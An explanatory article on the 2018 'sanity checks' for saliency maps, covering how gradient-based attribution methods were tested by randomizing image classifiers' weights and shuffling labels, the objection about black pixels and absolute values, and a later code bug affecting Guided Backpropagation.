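# "Local Explanation Methods Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values": an early test of saliency maps on randomized networks

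## Saliency maps and how two of them are compared

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to an image classifier's output. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is a short paper from a workshop at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It reported that several well-known methods for producing these maps gave similar results even after everything the classifier had learned was replaced with random numbers. Later that year, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), presented at NeurIPS, expanded the test and superseded the earlier paper. The test then became a common check on new methods.

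The classifiers in question are neural networks, which pass the pixel values of an image through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants known as biases, and (except for the last) applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole network as

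$$f(x) = W^{m}\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^{1}x+b^{1})\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^{m}$$

where $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the weights and biases of layer $l$. Training adjusts these parameters, so whatever the network has learned sits in them. The last layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Layers near the input are the lower layers, and those near the output are the upper ones. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of responses, or feature map, that preserves roughly where things are.

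These networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for $\phi$. It computes $\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some saliency methods differ only in how they treat the ReLU.

### The methods under test

Below, $S(x)$ is the logit of the class to be explained, $x$ is the image and $E(x)$ is the map. The simplest method takes the gradient:

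$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the class score. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and that function's weights are the gradient. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network.

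Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), justified the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero.

Both methods look only at the immediate surroundings of the image, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$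 that stands for the absence of any signal, typically a black image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(x_t)\, dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $x_t$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. The method averages the gradient along that line, then multiplies by the change in each pixel's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the change is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels sum to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, a property that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations approximates the integral. Because of the multiplication, both this method with a black baseline coded as zero and gradient times input give a black pixel a score of zero,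 however heavily the network relies on it.

Guided Backpropagation comes from a different line of work. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which image patterns excite the units in a network's higher layers, and they altered the backward pass to get clearer pictures. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal $R$ down from the output and blocks it at every ReLU that was inactive for the image at hand. Guided Backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative:

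$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[f>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}}>0]\;R_{\text{above}}$$

The bracketed terms equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the ReLU's output on the forward pass. Suppose four ReLUs receive the signals 2, −3, 4 and −1 from above, and only the first two are active. Ordinary backpropagation passes on 2, −3, 0, 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0, 0, 0. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Guided backpropagation also discards evidence against the class at every step, so it cannot identify negative influences on the output, as Wang and colleagues point out.

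Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, on the ground that this layer offers the best compromise between high-level content and spatial detail. They first average the gradient of the logit over the $Z$ positions of each feature map, which gives that map a weight, and then add up the weighted maps:

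$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{GradCAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The output shows which regions of the image speak for the class. It is coarse, a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for two widely used networks of the time, VGG and AlexNet. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map:

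$$E_{\text{GuidedGradCAM}} = E_{\text{GradCAM}} \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Its broad regions come from Grad-CAM and its edges and textures from Guided Backpropagation, so any weakness in Guided Backpropagation carries over to the product.

Two further methods add noise. The gradient of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed to average the fluctuation away:

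$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x+g_1)+E(x+g_2)+\dots+E(x+g_N)}{N}, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages their maps. The underlying map $E$ is usually the gradient, but any of the other methods can be used instead. Smilkov and colleagues thought the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

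VarGrad takes the variance of the same noisy maps where SmoothGrad takes their mean. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it in the workshop paper and credit the idea to Jaime Smith. Junghoon Seo and colleagues, in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), write it out as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

$$E_{\text{VG}}(x) = \frac{E(x+g_1)^2+E(x+g_2)^2+\dots+E(x+g_N)^2}{N} - E_{\text{SG}}(x)^2$$

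VarGrad gives a pixel a high score when its gradient varies a lot under small changes to the image. Because a variance is never negative, the score doesn't show whether the pixel is evidence for or against a class.

### No correct map to check against

The maps these methods produce can't be checked against a correct map, because nobody has one for an ordinary trained network. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as underdetermined. An image with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps have scores that sum to the prediction. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of importance that would pick one out. This has not changed much since 2018. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still begin their review of evaluation methods from the absence of any ground truth.

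Indirect tests of saliency maps existed before 2018, but Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted them. One test scrambles the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks whether the class score falls. But the score may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike the training images. Another test measures how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This assumes that the network relies on the object, when it may have learned to use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms.

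Others judged maps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues said they did so, following earlier work, because they had no ground truth. They inspected a random sample of 200 images, and one of their two criteria was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. They found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background. Springenberg and colleagues had also recommended the method for its sharper pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues went further than most by measuring how well Grad-CAM located objects (its best guess was wrong in 56.5 per cent of cases, against 61.1 per cent for the plain gradient). They also ran studies in which Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

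Judging saliency maps by visual coherence favors those that highlight what a person would have looked at. But users need faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and look worse than a misleading map that crisply outlines the boat.

### Why the map should depend on the weights

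Randomizing the weights avoids the need for a correct map, because the comparison is between two maps from the same method. The reasoning is easiest to follow on the example that Adebayo and colleagues use in the NeurIPS paper, a linear function of two inputs:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $w_1$ and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$, so the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. If training produces the weights (3, −1), the first input has three times as much influence as the second in the map, and in the opposite direction. If the weights are then replaced with random values, such as (−0.2, 0.9), the map becomes (−0.2, 0.9). The second input now has more influence, and both signs have flipped. For this function, the map and the parameters are the same two numbers, so the map changes whenever the parameters do. If a method's map stayed the same after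 the weights changed, it would be describing something other than the function.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the change in weights harder to see. For the input (10, 0.1), gradient times input gives (30, −0.1) with the trained weights and (−2, 0.09) with the random ones. The signs have flipped as before, but the first input still has by far the larger score in magnitude, because its value is a hundred times that of the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores, since the gradient of a linear function is $w$ all along the path. (The NeurIPS paper mistakenly derives $w/2$, which would make the scores sum to only half the difference in output.) VarGrad's map is zero for every choice of weights, because a constant gradient has no variance.

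In a deep network, the gradient depends on the weights of all the layers and on which ReLUs are active. It is hard to predict how much a saliency map will change when some of those weights change, so one has to measure it.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Comparing two maps first requires deciding whether to keep the signs of their scores. A signed map distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it, while an absolute map keeps only the size of each score. Neither is always better. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because a ball yields negative gradients when it is darker than its background and positive gradients when it is brighter. In MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white on black, a positive sign does indicate evidence for the class.

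The workshop paper's measure is the Spearman rank correlation. Adebayo and colleagues chose it because, in their view, the main use of a map lies in how it ranks the parts of the input. One ranks the pixels of each map from highest score to lowest, takes the difference $d$ between a pixel's two ranks, and computes, for $n$ pixels without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The value is 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 when one order reverses the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Here are two maps of a four-pixel image:

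| Pixel | Map A | Map B | Rank in A | Rank in B | $d^2$ | Rank by size, both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$, and the signed maps look almost unrelated. But the maps differ only in the signs of pixels 1 and 4, so their absolute values are identical and have a correlation of 1. The result therefore depends on whether absolute values are taken before the correlation is computed.

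Spearman correlation also ignores which pixels are neighbours, so shifting a finely detailed map sideways by one pixel can lower the correlation sharply even though a viewer would notice no difference. The NeurIPS paper adds the structural similarity index, or SSIM. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and equals 1 when they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues computed it on signed maps, in windows five pixels wide.

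## The 2018 workshop experiment and the objection to it

Adebayo and colleagues ran the workshop experiment on three networks. The first was Inception v3, a deep convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. The other two classified handwritten digits from MNIST. One was a small convolutional network (CNN), and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no filters and connects every unit to every unit in the layer below. Both had three hidden layers between the input and the output.

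Networks of this kind can lose a lot of accuracy when their weights are randomized. In the appendix to the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues report that the CNN classified 99.2 per cent of test digits correctly and the MLP 98.7 per cent. Inception v3 had the right class among its top five predictions for 93.9 per cent of test photographs.

### How the comparison worked

The random weights came from a bell curve with its tails cut off, centred on 0 and with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues applied them in two ways. Cascading randomization works down from the output. In the CNN, it first randomizes the output layer, then also the fully connected layer below it, then the second convolutional layer and finally the first. This yields four networks, the last of which has no learned weights. Independent randomization also yields four networks, but each has only one random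 layer, and the other layers keep their learned weights. The cascade shows how a map changes as the network loses more of its training, while the independent version shows which layers the map depends on.

For each damaged network, Adebayo and colleagues used the same image and method to compute a map as they had for the intact network. They compared the two maps side by side by eye, and computed the Spearman rank correlation between their absolute values. They used 200 images from each dataset.

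They had borrowed this measure from *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), in which Ghorbani, Abid and Zou used low correlations to show that small changes to an image could greatly change its saliency map. The workshop finding rested on a high correlation instead. If something artificially inflates the correlation, it therefore exaggerates the workshop finding, whereas it would understate the earlier one.

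### Results by method

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. These two results are not independent, because a Guided Grad-CAM map is computed partly from a Guided Backpropagation map. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first and then held steady as more layers were randomized. The plain gradient changed the most.

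The abstract is broader than these results. In it, Adebayo and colleagues write that networks with random weights produce explanations "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained networks, and they mention no exceptions. The title is just as general. But the plain gradient, on which most of the other methods build, did respond to the weights. Google's research website lists the paper with a different abstract that fits the results better. There, Adebayo and colleagues limit the claim to "several local explanation methods" and add that some pairs of maps were virtually indistinguishable.

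### The conjecture about lower layers

To explain the similarity, Adebayo and colleagues wrote the network as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the lower layers, which turn pixels into simple features such as edges, and $f$ is the upper layers, which turn those features into class scores. They conjectured that saliency maps mostly reflect $g$, and that the architecture shapes $g$ so strongly that the lower layers pick out low-level features even when their weights are random.

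The chain rule shows how each part enters the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial g}$$

The first factor describes how each pixel affects each low-level feature, and the second describes how each feature affects the logit. Randomizing the upper layers changes only the second factor. Suppose the first factor has a strong pattern, for example because many units respond along the outline of a bird and few respond to the plain sky behind it. The outline will then tend to appear in the map regardless of the weights in the upper layers.

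In support, Adebayo and colleagues cited earlier work on untrained networks. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) started from the puzzling result that a one-layer convolutional network with random filters, followed by a trained linear classifier, recognized 53 per cent of the images in a standard object-recognition test. Training the filters as well raised this only to 54.2 per cent.

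Saxe and colleagues analysed a unit that slides one filter across a patch of the image, squares the responses and adds them up. They proved that if the filter wraps around at the edges of the patch, the unit responds most strongly to a regular wave pattern at the filter's strongest frequency. For ordinary filters, this wave is nearly optimal. Shifting the wave sideways does not change the response. A random filter also has a strongest frequency, so a random unit still responds selectively to stripes of a particular width and direction, wherever they lie in the patch.

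Saxe and colleagues tested networks on grey versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The best network with random weights reached 53.2 per cent accuracy, and the best trained one reached 59.5 per cent. The random networks' accuracy came partly from convolution, which applies the same filter at every position. When the researchers used a different random filter at each position, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.8 on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

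Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how useful each layer of a network is by training a separate linear classifier, or probe, on its output. In an untrained convolutional network for MNIST, the probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the random layers, mostly at the first ReLU.

The third piece of evidence comes from networks that generate images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, found that such a network can remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts without learning from any other pictures. They concluded that the network's structure captures many low-level regularities of images before any learning. However, the method fits the weights to the one damaged picture, so they do not stay random.

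These findings make it plausible that random lower layers preserve the edges and textures of an image. But they concern what a network computes between image and output, and none of them involves a saliency map. The results of Saxe and colleagues and of Alain and Bengio also depended partly on a classifier trained on top of the random features. Adebayo and colleagues did not test their conjecture directly, for instance by removing the convolutional structure from an otherwise identical network and checking whether the maps stopped looking alike.

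Independent randomization only partly addresses the conjecture. In the abstract on Google's website, Adebayo and colleagues say that randomizing different portions of the network showed a significant reliance on low-level features. That reliance can explain why maps change little when the upper layers are randomized, but not why they would change little when the whole network is randomized, since that removes the learned low-level features too. This would require random lower layers to produce nearly the same features as trained ones, and the results for the plain gradient suggest that they often do not.

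There is also a simpler explanation for Integrated Gradients. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image's outline can reach the map without passing through any layer of the network.

### The objection: black pixels and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, both at Google, replied in June 2018 with *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, but suspected that the same problems affected other methods and datasets. They attributed the high correlations to two choices in the comparison.

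One problem was that the comparison included black pixels. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so two maps of the same digit agree exactly on most of their pixels, even if they come from unrelated networks.

The other problem was taking absolute values, which hides every change of sign between the trained and the random network. This also makes the first problem worse, because zero becomes the lowest possible score and all the black pixels end up together at the bottom of both rankings.

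A ten-pixel image shows both effects. Eight pixels are black. The trained network gives the other two pixels scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and the randomized network gives them −0.1 and 0.9. Tied pixels each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The short formula for Spearman correlation assumes no ties, so the calculation here uses the ordinary correlation coefficient of the ranks.

| Pixel | Trained score | Randomized score | Signed rank, trained | Signed rank, randomized | Absolute rank, trained | Absolute rank, randomized |
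|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 10 (black) | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The two maps look nearly identical, unrelated or opposite, depending on how one compares them. With absolute values over all ten pixels, only pixels 1 and 2 swap ranks, and the correlation is $39.5/40.5 \approx 0.98$. With signed values, pixel 1 drops from first place to last, and the correlation is $-4.5/40.5 \approx -0.11$. With absolute values on the two nonzero pixels alone, the order reverses and the correlation is −1, though two pixels without ties can only give 1 or −1.

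The effect is just as strong in a full-sized image. Suppose that a share $z$ of the pixels is black and that the absolute scores of the others are unrelated in the two maps. With ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between black and nonzero pixels contributes $z(1-z)/4$ to the variance of the ranks, and both maps have this part in common. The differences among the nonzero pixels contribute $(1-z)^3/12$, which the maps do not have in common. Dividing the common part by the total gives

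$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

If half the pixels are black, the correlation between the two maps is about 0.86. Sundararajan and Taly likewise found a correlation above 0.8 when they simulated random positive vectors that shared zeros in half their entries. If 80 per cent of the pixels are black, as is typical of MNIST, the correlation is about 0.98, and it would fall only to about 0.97 even if the two maps ranked the nonzero pixels in opposite orders. A value near 1 for Integrated Gradients on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence of whether the method responds to the weights.

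### What remained after the correction

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascading randomization on 50 randomly chosen MNIST images and compared the maps in three ways:

| Comparison of Integrated Gradients maps | Correlation as randomization proceeds |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Stays high |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0 |
| Absolute values, nonzero pixels only | Drops sharply at the output layer, then levels off near 0.4 |

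The signed correlation reaches 0 even though the black pixels are still in the comparison. When a map has about as many positive scores as negative ones, its zeros lie in the middle of the ranking, where they add almost nothing to the correlation.

Two unrelated rankings should have a correlation near 0, so the value of 0.4 needs explaining. Sundararajan and Taly attribute it to the multiplication by the image. They argue that once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, and the map amounts to the image times a random vector. Two such maps still share the image, so a grey pixel at the edge of a stroke tends to score lower in both than a white pixel in the middle. They multiplied MNIST images by pairs of random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The correlation between the trained and randomized networks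 levels off at about the same value.

In the workshop experiment, the correlation for Integrated Gradients held steady because it had reached a minimum set by the image, and the learned weights contributed little or nothing to the remaining correlation. By this measure, the method responds strongly to randomization as soon as the output layer changes. But part of every Integrated Gradients map comes from the image regardless of what the network has learned, and a viewer who sees only absolute values cannot tell how large that part is.

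Sundararajan and Taly also attributed the visual similarity to absolute values, and recommended showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their pictures, parts of a digit 8 flip from positive to negative as the randomization proceeds. The trained network's map seems to highlight whole strokes, while the maps from randomized networks look disjointed. These observations are again based on looking at a few digits by eye.

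Their pictures also stretch each map to the full range of brightness, which they acknowledge hides its overall size. Below each picture they give the sum of the map's scores, which by completeness equals the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline. This sum approached 0 as the network became random. Rank correlation cannot detect such a change, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order intact. But the fall in the sum is weaker evidence than the change of signs. Small weights tend to produce small logits, so some of the fall probably reflects the small standard deviation, 0.01, that Adebayo and colleagues chose for the random weights.

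Sundararajan and Taly argued only that the workshop paper did not seem to show that local explanation methods are untrustworthy. "We do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy," they wrote. They also agreed that the display of saliency maps needed more work, because people look at the pictures and not at the numbers.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply does not affect the result for Guided Backpropagation. They ran no tests on that method, and it does not multiply by the image, so its scores for black pixels need not be zero. The point about black pixels also applies less to ImageNet, because few photographs are mostly black. But absolute values can hide changes of sign in any dataset, and multiplying a photograph by two different random vectors will still give somewhat similar results.

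The arXiv version of the workshop paper dates from October 2018, four months after the reply. It keeps the broad abstract, with a note that the NeurIPS paper subsumes the work and addresses Sundararajan and Taly's concerns. In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues report correlations for both signed and absolute maps.

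## How the NeurIPS paper revised the test and its verdicts

In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested more methods, compared the maps in more ways and reached different verdicts for different methods. They no longer claimed that local explanation methods in general lack sensitivity to a network's weights. Michael Muelly and Moritz Hardt had joined the four original authors.

The new experiments covered Grad-CAM on its own as well as Guided Grad-CAM, and added Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. For Inception v3, the cascade now ran in 17 steps from the logits down to the first convolution. Random weights drawn from a uniform distribution gave the same results as those drawn from a normal distribution.

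Besides the Spearman correlation of both absolute and signed maps, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and a measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) for ImageNet photographs. HOG divides a map into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and records the directions of the edges in each block. These gradients are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of the logit. The similarity of two maps is the correlation between their histograms.

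Adebayo and colleagues checked these measures for a general upward bias by comparing real maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. This rules out such a bias, but not the problem Sundararajan and Taly had raised, which arises when both maps contain the same image.

### The verdicts

| Method | Reported effect of cascading randomization | Verdict in 2018 |
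|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Passes |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change at any step | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change at any step | Fails |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but signed correlation falls to about 0 | Neither |

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation reached zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This matches what Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST and supports their point that taking absolute values hides a real change. On Inception v3, the signed curves for these two methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed the test.

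Their appearance kept them from passing. In the maps of the example photograph, a junco, the bird's shape remained recognizable after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Absolute correlation, SSIM and HOG also showed that these maps resembled the originals. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a person looking at such maps cannot tell a trained network from one with very different weights. They therefore kept the workshop paper's warning but applied it to judging maps by eye rather than to the methods' sensitivity.

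Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1. This hides the fall that Sundararajan and Taly had reported in the sum of the scores, but Adebayo and colleagues argued that a viewer usually cannot see the sum.

The paper sets no numerical threshold for passing, and its measures do not always agree. Grad-CAM passes, yet its SSIM stays clustered with the two failing methods at the top of the chart. Adebayo and colleagues do not discuss this. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and contain large areas of zero, and SSIM gives a perfect score to any pair of patches that are both zero. If so, the high SSIM is little evidence against Grad-CAM, but the verdicts still depended on judgement about which measure to believe.

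Another limit of the verdicts is that passing is only a minimum requirement. Adebayo and colleagues framed the test as a search for invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that leave a map unchanged. A method is unfit for any task that depends on something its maps don't respond to. Someone debugging a network, for example, needs a map that responds to the network's weights. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers remarked that the test can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

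### An error in the guided methods

The result for Guided Backpropagation was partly wrong. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, could not reproduce it. In two deep convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, their maps for random weights looked very different from those for trained weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers.

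In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues accept that randomizing the lower layers distorts the Guided Backpropagation map. They maintain that the method is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers and that the map from a fully random network still looks much like the input image.

The verdict still holds in this narrower form. When Sixt and colleagues randomized only the last layer of VGG-16, the map stayed the same, although that layer determines the predicted class. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the failure in these terms and adds that some layers of a large, unpruned network may contribute little to its output, so a faithful map might not change when they are randomized. This explanation does not apply to the last layer, because randomizing it scrambles the output.

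The result for Guided Grad-CAM is in more doubt. The reviewer who called the test a check for bad explanations also noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submission looked "pixel for pixel" the same as the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. They should differ, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. In one submitted figure, Grad-CAM gave no weight to the top left corner, but the Guided Grad-CAM map was not blank there.

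The same reviewer had objected to the description of Grad-CAM, and the published paper describes it correctly. But its text does not mention the identical maps, and the later correction discusses only Guided Backpropagation. The published verdicts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so if Grad-CAM changes when the top layers become random and Guided Backpropagation does not, Guided Grad-CAM must change too. A report of no change at all would make sense if the code had drawn the Guided Backpropagation map twice. A correctly computed Guided Grad-CAM map would probably keep its fine detail while the highlighted region moved.

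### Training on shuffled labels

The second test in the NeurIPS paper changes the data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of all training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network on them. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing which image has which label. Each network they trained matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on test images. They then compared the network's maps for the test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

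Adebayo and colleagues reason that a method whose maps stay the same cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels, since shuffling the labels destroyed that relationship. Their example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a diagnosis looks the same after a model is trained on these scans, a doctor could not have learned from it how the scan relates to the disease.

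They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with the CNN and the MLP. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive scores to most of the digit. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained, as in the first test. An analyst could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing that applies to new digits.

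Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues was not fully convinced. To memorize an image, a network has to find features that distinguish it from other images, and these may be the same features that help to classify it. Two networks might both rely on the loop of a 6, one to recognize sixes and the other to recall an arbitrary label. A faithful method would then highlight the loop in both cases and appear to fail the test. The reviewer agreed that one would hope for some difference, but still wanted a thorough discussion of the point after the authors' reply.

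The objection makes a similar map ambiguous in this test. It is weaker against the first test, where a fully random network has learned no features of either kind. A changed map is also ambiguous, because two networks trained on the true labels may produce different maps if they start from different weights. The paper does not compare such networks, so it is unclear how much of the change in the gradient maps comes from the labels.

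### How the image gets into the map

If a network's weights are random, a recognizable bird in its saliency map can't come from the weights. One possible source is the input itself, which some methods multiply by the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues took ImageNet photographs $x$, drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ in place of gradients, and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$. The products were similar even though the vectors were unrelated. The researchers concluded that methods that multiply by the input may mostly return the image whenever the gradient is noisy, as it usually is.

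Logarithms show how strong the effect is, because they turn the product into a sum: $\log|x_iu_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$. The first term is common to both maps and the second is not, so the correlation between the logarithms of the two absolute maps is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

For normally distributed $u$, the second variance is $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$, however large or small the random values are on average. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first variance is 1 and the correlation is about 0.45, close to the 0.42 that Sundararajan and Taly measured with MNIST images and random vectors. The image therefore clearly affects the absolute map, but "dominates" would be too strong a word for an image like this. The signs of the two products are unrelated as long as the random values are centred on zero.

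The reviewer who doubted the shuffled-label test also objected that all methods that multiply by the input treat zero as a special value. This makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means that there is no stroke, but there is no reason why black should count for less than grey or white in a photograph. The reviewer saw this as the main reason to avoid such methods and the similarity of the maps as only a side effect.

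The NeurIPS paper mistakenly gives $w/2$ for Integrated Gradients on a linear function because it includes an extra factor $\alpha$, the position along the path, inside the integral. The correct map is $(x-\bar{x}) \odot w$. Halving every score would not affect any ranking, and the experiments do not depend on the mistake.

### Edges from a single convolution

Multiplication cannot explain why an image would show up in a plain gradient map. For this, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

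$$L(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big((w*x)_{ij},\,0\big)$$

Each pixel affects the nine positions around it. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. An inactive ReLU passes nothing back, so the derivative is a sum of those filter weights that belong to active positions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The brightness of the image affects the derivative only by determining which positions are active. In a uniform area, all nine neighbours are in the same state, so the derivative is either the sum of all the weights or zero. Near an edge, some neighbours may be active and others not, which gives a different value and makes the edge stand out in the map.

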